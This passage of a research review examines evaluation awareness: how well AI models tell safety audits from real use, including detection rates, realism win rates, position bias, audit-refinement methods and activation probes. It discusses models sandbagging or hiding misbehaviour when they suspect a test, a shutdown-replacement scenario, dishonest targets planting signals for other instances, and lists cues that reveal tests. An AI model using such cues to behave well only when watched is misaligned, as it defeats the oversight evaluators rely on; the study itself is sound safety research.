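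Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues chose questions for each judge from a pool of 20. Most of these ask directly whether the transcript comes from a test, but three are indirect, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. For each judge, the researchers tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set, but it didn't improve the AUROC for three of the six judges they compared.

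Whether a model classes a transcript as a test can depend on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the likely motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it classed at most 5% of the SWE-bench and GDPval transcripts as tests. That rose to more than 89% when they asked where the same transcripts originated. Both answers are defensible because these benchmarks are tests built from practical work.

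### The model that wrote the deployment transcripts

Judges' ratings of real sessions depend on the style of the model that wrote the assistant's side, as well as on the situation. Li and colleagues had six models judge about 50 real sessions from each of six assistant models. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, with scores averaging 0.155 lower than the other models' sessions (lower means more realistic). Judges showed little preference for sessions by models from their own family.

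An analysis of variance, which divides the spread in scores among its possible sources, attributed 11.25% of the spread to the author model, 27.08% to the judge, 3.21% to particular combinations of the two, and the remaining 58.47% to everything else. Li and colleagues argue that the author model's share should be zero because all of these sessions were real.

Judges therefore look better at detecting tests when the deployment sample has many Claude sessions, and worse when it has many GPT or Gemini sessions. This affects studies that use donated logs such as SWE-chat, where Claude Code sessions predominate.

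The cause could have been the models' replies or their users' requests. To separate the two, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the first request and the first reply, then had the judge replace the reply with its own. The gap between the models whose sessions looked most and least like tests shrank from 0.147 to 0.096, and the order reversed. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 had made the most test-like requests, but its replies had made those sessions look the most real.

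Replacing only the end of a conversation doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues removed the last one, three, five or nine messages from real conversations and had each judge write new ones. The original author still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance, and this share didn't fall steadily as the judge replaced more messages. The earlier messages keep their original style, and nine messages are a small part of a long agent session.

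Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible. Where there are too few, they correct the scores of the deployment transcripts in four steps:

1. Group the transcripts by author family and by type (chat or agentic).
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's mean.
3. Convert the result back into a score, using the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores for its own family.
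4. Add 10% of the converted score to 90% of the original.

Suppose a Claude judge gives a GPT coding session a score of 0.8, which is one standard deviation above the mean for its group (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.2). If the judge's scores for Claude sessions have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the converted score is one standard deviation above that mean, or 0.6. The corrected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. The converted score has a weight of only 0.1 because some groups are small, which makes their means unreliable.

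The correction raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 across six judges and brought it closer to the result with own-family transcripts alone. (The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.) But some of the gain may come from breaking ties. A judge with five questions can give only six different scores, so many test and deployment transcripts probably tie. In the small example above, lowering the tied deployment score from 0.4 to 0.39 would raise the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.917, although the judge would be no better at recognising tests. A tester could check for this by making equally small changes to the scores without regard to author and seeing how much the AUROC rises.

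### OpenAI's detection rates for GPT-5.2

A company with its own logs can avoid differences between the models that wrote the transcripts. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce all the transcripts in their comparison, then had separate instances of GPT-5.2 classify them.

| Source of transcripts | Number | Classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | about 300,000 | 5.38% |
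| Scheming tests | about 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Reward-hacking tests | about 1,000 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench | about 3,000 | 100% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | about 1,000 | 99.93% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 809 | 99.51% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 360 | 98.89% |

Scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues goals that the user didn't set, and reward-hacking tests check whether it exploits flaws in the scoring. GPT-5.2 recognised the two private tests almost as reliably as the public ones, so it can't have relied mainly on remembering published benchmarks. Its reasoning referred to the format cues mentioned earlier, such as exam-style questions.

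When a judge gives a single yes-or-no answer, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which was about 0.97 or higher here for every group of tests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the versions on either side of GPT-5.2, reached only 0.80 and 0.83 in EvalDetectBench. The different transcripts probably explain much of the gap. EvalDetectBench's deployment set includes many harmful chats and coding sessions, while OpenAI's sample was ordinary ChatGPT traffic and excluded Codex. The 5.38% figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would mistake a real coding session for a test.

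Other models do mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings clustered at a few values, and the model sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. Souly and colleagues loaded each session into a model's context as the model's own history, then asked whether it had been a test. Models said yes about as often for real coding sessions as for similar tasks in the improved simulator. Without the real sessions for comparison, a tester might have blamed the simulator for the models' suspicion.

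### Details that give a test away

Test formats are the easiest cue to recognise. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models explain their verdicts on whether they were seeing a test or real use, then sorted the explanations by whether they cited the task format, artificial inputs (such as mock websites and simplified variable names), memory of a known benchmark, or reasoning about the purpose of the request. Format and artificial inputs accounted for over 90% of the explanations from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% from models with around 12 billion. Changing the format may therefore do less to disguise a test from a larger model, but the study included no model above about 14 billion parameters.

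The reasons a model gives for its verdict may also differ from what caused it. Singh and Chaudhary had another model rewrite prompts that the small models had classed as tests, and the verdict changed in 39% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. But the rewriting also added wording associated with deployment, so the result doesn't show that the original format caused the models to class the prompts as tests. Changing one detail at a time would help isolate the cause.

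Some test instructions mention grading. In one GDPval task, the user asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds that the final message will also be graded. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too, and classified the request as practical.

Placeholder names are another cue. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), on whether models will run a marketplace scam, includes a remark that the "example.com handles" suggest a simulation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to put specific and varied names and locations in the seed instructions. The tester's writing style can be harder to disguise. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised models' estimates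 of the probability that they were being tested by 13% to 27%, even when the system prompt described a real deployment.

Souly and colleagues noticed that the tools in automated audits can look suspiciously convenient. Anthropic also lists inconsistent tool responses, implausible users and obviously planted honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to misbehave. An example would be a file of administrator passwords in the first folder an agent opens.

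Files can also be too tidy. Kissane and colleagues studied a judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly picked out the audit from a pair of transcripts. The judge sometimes cited audits that were "too clean", unrealistic users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. When the auditor was given real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts, the judge cited the first three problems less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

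Implausibly high stakes can arouse suspicion even in real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it judged harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a scenario that looks like a test to one model may not to another. Testers often can't remove such cues because, as Anthropic points out, many audits need to give the target unusual authority, sensitive information or contradictory goals to trigger the behaviour under study.

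### How likely a flagged transcript is to be a test

Even a judge that catches 99% of tests can be wrong most of the time when it flags a transcript, if tests are rare. Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 comes from a test and that the judge also flags 5.38% of real transcripts, as GPT-5.2 did. Out of 100,000 transcripts:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 | 99 | 1 |
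| Deployment | 99,900 | 5,375 | 94,525 |

When one transcript in 1,000 comes from a test, only 99 of the 5,474 transcripts the judge flags, or about 2%, are tests. If one in ten came from a test, 67% of the flagged transcripts would be tests. At one in 1,000, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

If an agent with these detection rates took more risks whenever it suspected a test, it would therefore take most of those extra risks in real use. If it knew the rates and had no other evidence, it should conclude that a flagged situation was probably real. But models may not reason this way, and may assume that tests are much more common. The 2% is an average over all flags, and some evidence is far stronger. If a certain fake error message appeared in half of all tests but only one in a million real transcripts, an agent that saw it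 could be 99.8% sure it was in a test.

The low figure also doesn't prevent a model from hiding bad behaviour from testers. The model could behave well whenever it classed a case as a possible test. In the example, it would behave well in 99 of the 100 tests and could still misbehave in 94,525 real cases. False alarms would make it miss only about 5% of its opportunities to misbehave.

Detection rates don't show how often models notice a test unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the model judging the transcript answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. The judge also reads the finished transcript, while an agent has to act before it knows how the session will develop.

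Telling agents that they are in a test has had mixed effects in experiments. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an agent only this made no significant difference to its performance on safety tests. Telling it the test's objective did change performance, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted it in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a single environment, which added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result for Fable 5.2 may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

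## Comparing test and deployment transcripts in pairs

A judge that reads one transcript at a time has to decide how suspicious a transcript must look before it counts as a test. It doesn't have to decide this when it sees a test transcript next to a deployment transcript and is asked which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one.

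### How to calculate and read a win rate

Kissane and colleagues pair each test transcript with every transcript in a sample of real use. They prompt the judge to rank the two by realism, telling it that one comes from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user. If the judge ranks a test transcript above 5 of 25 real ones, that transcript's win rate is 20%. The overall win rate is the average across all test transcripts. Fifty test transcripts and 25 real ones give 1,250 comparisons, but these are much less informative than 1,250 independent ones, because one unusual real transcript affects 50 of them.

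If tests and deployment produced the same distribution of transcripts, a judge shown one of each in random order would identify the real one half the time on average. Parity therefore corresponds to a win rate of 50%, where the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as real. A higher rate isn't better, because it means the judge has noticed a difference and misread it. If a judge picks the test transcript as real in 90% of pairs, reversing its answers would correctly identify the test transcript 90% of the time.

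The win rate is 1 minus the AUROC for any judge that gives each transcript a fixed score for how test-like it is and picks the lower-scoring one as real. An ideal judge does this with the best possible scores. In the previous section's example, with three test transcripts and four deployment transcripts, the judge would get 10 of the 12 pairs right and one wrong, and would have to guess on the tied pair. Counting the tie as half, the win rate would be 1.5/12 = 12.5%, which is 1 minus the AUROC of 0.875. Psychologists rely on the same relationship. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* summarises observers' ratings with the AUROC because, under reasonable assumptions, it equals the share of correct answers when people must choose between two options.

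The earlier bound on the total variation distance (TV) can therefore be written in terms of the win rate:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × win rate)

The bound also holds for imperfect judges because, sampling error aside, no judge can have a lower win rate than the ideal judge. The bound is 0 at a win rate of 50%, as it was for a judge with 50% accuracy.

### Real coding tasks run again in a simulator

Souly and colleagues used pairs to test whether a simulated coding environment looked real when the tasks were ordinary. They took logs of Claude Code sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, had a model summarise the task in each one, and gave the summaries to an auditor to simulate. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and built a scaffold that closely imitated it, copying its tools, the pattern of its requests and the way it manages long conversations.

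The judge received a simulated session and a real one in random order, with one of eight differently worded prompts, and wrote a short explanation before answering. The most accurate judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, correctly identified the simulated session 62% of the time, a win rate of 38% for the simulations. Most of the Claude models tested did worse than chance.

The scaffold also made audits more realistic when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri audit more test-like than the new scaffold's audit in 74% of pairs. But in comparisons with real sessions, the audits were still recognizable as tests because of their high stakes.

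The comparison on ordinary tasks did not control for which model wrote the assistant's side of the sessions. Sonnet 4.5 wrote it in all the real sessions, whereas each judge wrote it in the simulated sessions that judge saw. Li and colleagues later found that the author's style affects how real a session looks, so the Opus judges may have been reacting partly to style.

### Giving the auditor real material

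Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a folder of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use, along with an index and tools for copying these files into an audit. They tried this on five reward-hacking scenarios. In each, a user asks the target to fix some code so that a failing test passes, without changing the test. One condition in the test is impossible to satisfy, so the target can pass only by cheating.

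The researchers ran ten audits of each scenario, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge, and compared them with 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions. The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. As a result, the lower bound on total variation distance (TV) implied by the judge's answers fell from 0.70 to 0.19.

Some of the codebases closely matched the scenarios. For example, one scenario involved a bug in a plotting library, and one codebase contained a real bug from such a library. When the codebases were less relevant, the win rate was slightly lower, and the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own. Real material also made three routine coding tasks look more realistic.

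Adding real material did little for a scenario about shutdown. The target works through a queue of simple coding tasks, then gets an alert that a new model will replace it, along with access to the script that will shut it down. With real material, the win rate stayed near 0% against the mixed set of coding sessions and WildChat conversations. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. In this case, the scenario held the win rate down more than the files and tools did.

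Chat audits had a similar problem. In a companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, the auditor was given a tool that wrote user messages in the style of real WildChat users. The win rate rose from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the first message of each conversation, but did not improve when it saw whole conversations. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful subject matter and stories that developed too neatly. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, it also cited harmful subject matter, but rarely neat stories. The neatness therefore looks like a flaw in the simulation, while the objection to harmful subjects is at least partly a bias of the judge.

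### Which real transcripts to compare with

If a judge tends to label harmful conversations as simulated even when they are real, a 50% win rate is the wrong goal for some tests. Suppose an auditor could reproduce harmful WildChat conversations perfectly, and the judge picked a harmful conversation as the real one in 10% of pairs with coding sessions and 35% of pairs with vulnerable users' conversations. In pairs with other harmful conversations, the rate would be 50%. Kissane and colleagues' mixed set has ten transcripts of each kind, so the perfect simulation's win rate against it would be (10 + 35 + 50)/3, or about 32%.

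A tester can measure this ceiling by having the judge compare real transcripts of the relevant kind with the rest of the deployment sample, as Kissane and colleagues did. If real harmful conversations win 32% of the time, a harmful audit that wins 30% of the time is about as realistic as the judge can recognise. A tester who wants the test to have the same mix of requests as deployment should still aim for 50%, because an excess of harmful requests is then a real difference between the test and deployment.

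The deployment sample can also give the judge irrelevant clues. Kissane and colleagues tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts and asking the judge to find it. They abandoned this method partly because the judge detected differences such as the audit being much longer than the WildChat conversations around it. They suspected that the judge was just choosing the odd one out, rather than treating length as a sign of a test. Pairs make that strategy harder, since one real transcript doesn't show what is typical of the others. But if nearly all the audits are long and nearly all the real conversations are short, using pairs doesn't remove that mismatch.

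### Refining each step of an audit

Newer models are harder to fool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make audits more convincing by spending more computing time on each of the auditor's actions. They call the method critique refinement, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
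2. A separate instance of the target model reads the conversation so far and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like deployment.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another instance of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with the surviving version, then continues the audit with the winner.

In the main experiment, the auditor refined four drafts twice each and then compared them in a knockout tournament. The target received only the winning draft.

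The researchers also tested DISH, an add-on that runs a real scaffold and has a model write the tool results. They ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. Each target model therefore received the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders it would get in deployment.

Each target judged its own audits against 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions. The table shows the realism win rates. The tests used 149 seed instructions of all kinds for critique refinement and 24 about coding agents for DISH.

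| Target and judge | Standard Petri, all kinds | Critique refinement, all kinds | Standard Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods raised the win rate for every target they were tried on, but the highest win rate in the table is 26%, far below parity. The improvements from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave every target its highest win rate in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The real material that had worked well for Kissane and colleagues didn't raise GPT-5.5's win rate above 1%.

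Differences between the rows are hard to interpret because the judge changes along with the target. The audits of Opus 4.8 may have been less convincing than those of Sonnet 4.6, or Opus 4.8 may be better at spotting audits.

The judge could also have been responding only to the real system prompt that DISH supplies. To test this, Ahlqvist and colleagues removed system prompts, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts before the judge saw them. DISH still improved on standard Petri for most targets, but almost all of the gain disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

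In an earlier version of the experiment, critique refinement raised the win rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 83%. This moved the rate further from 50%, though Ahlqvist and colleagues count it as an improvement. Haiku 4.5 evidently responded to some difference between the audits and the real transcripts, and usually labeled the audits as real.

### The cost to the test itself

An auditor can make an audit look more realistic by leaving out the test itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had judges score each audit from 0 to 1 on adherence, meaning how faithfully it carried out its seed instruction. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, refining a single draft 16 times raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34% but lowered adherence from 0.89 to 0.79. Generating more drafts without refining them kept adherence steady but barely improved realism.

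Adherence fell most in GPT-5.5's audits, from 0.88 to 0.73 in the main experiment. In two of these audits, the auditor gave the target routine work until the turn limit and never reached the situation it was supposed to test. GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor caused the drop. Adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 gave the advice instead, but not when Opus 4.8 was used as the target or to choose between drafts. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the specific aim of the seed instruction, compared with about 9% of GPT-5.5's.

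The loss of adherence doesn't explain the whole gain in realism, because the win rate still rose when the researchers counted only seed instructions for which adherence had hardly fallen. However, they had no human ratings to check the adherence scores against.

### Holding the task fixed

High stakes could explain many of the low win rates, since most of the coding scenarios involved something like a chance for the target to copy itself elsewhere. To remove this possible cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real Claude Code sessions donated by research fellows and gave the auditor only the first user message from each. The auditor simulated the rest, and the judge compared the result with the original session in both orders. All transcripts stopped before a second user message, so no simulated user could reveal the test in a later message.

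Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points, depending on the target. But the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with either critique refinement or DISH, and combining the two methods gave no consistent further gain. Since the request was the same in both transcripts, the judge must have found differences in the simulated environment or in the assistant's replies. Some of these may again be differences in style, because the researchers used the same 50 sessions for all their targets, so most targets can't have been the model that wrote a given session.

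Giving both transcripts the same task made the simulation easier to spot. With Opus 4.7 as target and judge, standard Petri's win rate was 15% when the judge compared each simulated session with its original, but 21.8% when it compared each one with all 50 real sessions. This may be because differences between tasks distract the judge. When both transcripts start from the same request, the judge can compare the files and command outputs.

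Newer models may have become much better at recognising simulations, but comparing these results with the 38% that follows from Souly and colleagues' best detection rate can't show it, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Ahlqvist and colleagues used newer judges, another organisation's sessions and a single prompt for the judge. They also paired each simulation with the session it imitated, and their auditor worked from the user's actual message instead of a summary of the task. Having the newer models judge Souly and colleagues' original transcripts would separate the effect of better judges from the other differences.

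### The order of the transcripts

A judge's choice can also depend on which transcript comes first. Menon tested this in the August 2026 critique *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, using ten audits about shutdown and scheming and ten technical WildChat conversations. Two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, compared every audit with every conversation in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when the audit came second, depending on the scenario. With Opus 4.5, it was 7 to 9 points higher. When one transcript came first, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation", but it accepted the same transcript as genuine research work when it came second.

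Sonnet 4.5 was also Kissane and colleagues' main judge. Menon repeated the experiment on audits made with their real material and found a similar bias towards the second position. In a small trial with Opus 4.5 as the judge, those audits won none of 50 comparisons, even in the second position. Position bias alone wouldn't explain the rise in win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% if both sets of audits appeared second equally often. But the trial suggests that a win rate from one judge may not hold for a stronger one.

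Position bias is common when models compare texts, though its strength and direction vary. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. Testers therefore have to measure the bias of each judge they use.

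The usual way to correct for order effects is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose audits win 10% of the time when they come first and 50% when they come second. A study that always put them second would report parity, but the average over both orders is 30%. Souly and colleagues randomised the order, and Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced it.

Averaging doesn't fully remove the bias. A judge that always called the second transcript real would produce a balanced win rate of exactly 50%, the same as perfect realism would. Even a weaker bias can pull the average towards 50%. *DIAL* (2026) describes models of paired comparisons that estimate the effect of order separately. In the simplest model, coming second multiplies the odds of winning by some factor and coming first divides them by the same factor. In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 in second place and 1 to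 9 in first place, so the factor is 3. Without the effect of order, the odds would be 1 to 3, a win rate of 25% instead of the average of 30%.

It also helps to report how often the verdict changes with the order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) queried judges about each pair in both orders and found inconsistent answers in 25% of pairs for its most consistent judge and 76% for its least consistent. If a win rate differs by 43 points between the two orders, at least 43% of verdicts changed. Many of the judge's "wins" would then reflect position more than realism.

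Position bias may also explain an inconsistency in Ahlqvist and colleagues' results. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, DISH won 13.6% of its comparisons with real sessions, while standard Petri won 15.8%. Yet when the judge compared the two kinds of simulation directly, it preferred DISH 59.2% of the time. The researchers found the same contradiction on individual tasks in 13 of 250 cases. In all 13, standard Petri had beaten the real session in one order and lost in the other, as would happen if the judge couldn't decide between them and chose by position. The researchers suggest instead that the transcripts were realistic in different respects. Under either explanation, win rates against real sessions don't reliably show which of two simulations the judge would find more realistic.

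### Pairs and single scores disagree

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone from 0 to 10. Every audit had a lower average score than every real conversation, so a judge that always picked the transcript it rated higher on average would have had a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with both orders counted equally, Sonnet 4.5 still picked the audit as real in between 28% and 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario. Opus 4.5 did so in between 4.4% and 7%.

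Some disagreement is expected. Menon averaged three ratings of each transcript before comparing them, which cancels some of the judge's random errors, whereas the win rate counts every verdict, including the mistaken ones. But random error seems unlikely to explain all of a 45-point gap.

There are arguments for both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites research in which distracting details changed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. It also notes that pairs can reveal smaller differences when they contain nothing meant to mislead the judge. Kissane and colleagues preferred pairs partly because single ratings clustered around a few values and sometimes marked real sessions as unrealistic. A tester trying to improve an audit learns more from a win rate that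 rises from 5% to 8% than from a rating that stays at 2.

The method that better separates tests from deployment should count for more when deciding whether the two can be distinguished. Single scores separated all of Menon's audits from all of the real conversations, and a 45% win rate when the same transcripts were compared in pairs doesn't cancel that evidence. However, the sample was small, and the judges may have had an easy cue because the audits involved tools while the real transcripts were chats. Single scores are also closer to an agent's own position, since an agent has no second transcript to compare with its situation. Menon leaves open which method better reflects the awareness that matters in a real test.

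### Optimising against the judge

A high win rate is weaker evidence of realism if the tester used the same judge to improve the test. Suppose audits contain placeholder email addresses, which the judge detects, and files with impossible dates, which it misses. The tester would remove the addresses but leave the dates. The win rate could then reach 50% even though checking the dates would still identify every audit. OpenAI's Codex simulation carries a similar risk because its simulator and discriminator came from the same model family.

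Chance errors can also inflate the result. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with a simpler method on the same budget, in which the auditor explored several branches and the researchers kept the most realistic one. When they used the same comparisons to choose and score the branch, Sonnet 4.6's win rate was 25.8%. When they used half the real transcripts to choose it and the other half to score it, the rate was 17.6%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for standard Petri, so the apparent improvement came from choosing branches that had scored well by chance.

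Fresh transcripts solve that problem but don't help with flaws the judge never detects. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* gives a good reason to use the target as the judge anyway. The aim is to reduce the target's own awareness of being tested, so cues that only another model would detect matter less. But in the middle of a long task, the target might detect cues it missed when comparing two transcripts, and a later version of the model might detect more.

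Ahlqvist and colleagues also swapped the judges, so that GPT-5.5 judged Opus 4.8's coding audits and Opus 4.8 judged GPT-5.5's. Critique refinement and DISH still improved on standard Petri, and combining them still gave the highest win rate, although the size of the gains changed. One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts for remarks about being tested, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. A model had already flagged all 65, and the analysis treated unflagged transcripts as free of such remarks. Of 52 matched pairs of audits, the refined audit was rated lower in 31 and higher in 4. Both checks suggest that refinement removed real flaws rather than just exploiting one judge's quirks.

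Neither check would protect a tester from a target that answered dishonestly. The target could call obvious simulations real and produce a reassuring win rate. During critique refinement, its suggestions could also plant signs in the audit that other instances of the same model would recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning of this kind and expect they could detect it in current models. A tester could get suggestions from a different model, but that model might overlook the details that make the target suspicious.

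## Whether greater realism changes what an agent does

Testers disguise audits largely because they worry that an agent will behave better if it recognises a test. This worry combines three claims that each need their own evidence: a model can recognise a test when asked, it does so unprompted while working, and it acts differently as a result.

Labelled transcripts can show that a model is able to tell tests from deployment. To show that it recognises tests unprompted, researchers need evidence from the test itself, because asking the model about tests suggests the idea. To show that recognition changes behaviour, they need an experiment that alters recognition and keeps the rest of the test the same. If an agent refuses more often in runs where it mentions a test, that correlation isn't enough, because the most harmful requests may have caused both the refusals and the remarks. The agent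 might refuse the same requests in deployment.

### What a model writes about being tested

Developers usually look for unprompted recognition by having a judge search transcripts for verbalised evaluation awareness, which misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which two measures moved in opposite directions:

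| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and answers to a direct question as closer to an upper bound. On that reading, Opus 4.5 recognized about 11% to 12.5% of the tests as tests while working, and Opus 4.6 recognized between 2.3% and 45.5%. The second range contains the first, so the figures don't show which model recognized more.

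A model may also stop mentioning that it is being tested while the test remains easy to recognise. In an early version of their experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues reduced Opus 4.7's score for verbalised awareness from 19% to under 1% by refining the auditor's actions. When the same model compared the refined audits with real transcripts, it still identified the audit in 89% of pairs.

Comparisons between companies are especially weak because judges can't read every model's reasoning. Ahlqvist and colleagues had full reasoning for Sonnet 4.6, only summaries for Opus 4.8, and sometimes neither for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Real requests can also lead a model to mention a possible test. This happened in about 1% of responses when Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful opening messages from WildChat users, so a similar rate in an audit of harmful requests would not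 be evidence that the audit looked artificial.

### Probes of a model's internal activity

A language model converts text into activations, long lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total separates test prompts from deployment prompts.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real use and once as a test. At each layer, they calculated

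v = average over the pairs of (deployment activation − test activation)

probe score = (activation · v) / |v|

A higher score means a prompt looks more like deployment. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for the deployment prompts and (1, 1) for the test prompts. Then v would be (2, 0), and the probe would rank new prompts by the first number alone.

The researchers tested the probes on WildChat requests and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Reporting the best layer somewhat overstates the probes' performance, and probes at several layers scored below chance, especially in the Olmo models.

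Heidari and colleagues then sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe scores barely predicted GPT-5.4's scores. The rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from random directions.

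The weak correlation is less surprising given that almost every response scored 0, which prevents even a perfect probe from producing a high rank correlation. With each response counted separately, the highest possible correlation was about 0.41 for the model that verbalised most and 0.07 for the one that verbalised least. All 1,000 prompts also came from a benchmark, so the comparison left out the difference between tests and deployment that the probe was built to find. The study shows that a model's activations can separate tests from real requests even when it rarely verbalises, but not that the models had concluded they were being tested.

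Internal measures can miss awareness too. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of turns had an internal sign of awareness but no remark from the model about being tested, 0.8% had a remark but no internal sign, and 0.3% had both. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. A tester who counted only remarks would have missed most of the turns with an internal sign, but the internal method found no sign in nearly three-quarters of the turns with a remark.

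### Testing or prompt format?

A probe that separates benchmark questions from chat messages may be detecting only the benchmark format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting real chat requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. She compared an ordinary probe, trained on benchmark questions and casual chat requests, with one trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats. The table shows how often each probe labelled prompts as tests.

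| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in conversational form | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure barely affected it.

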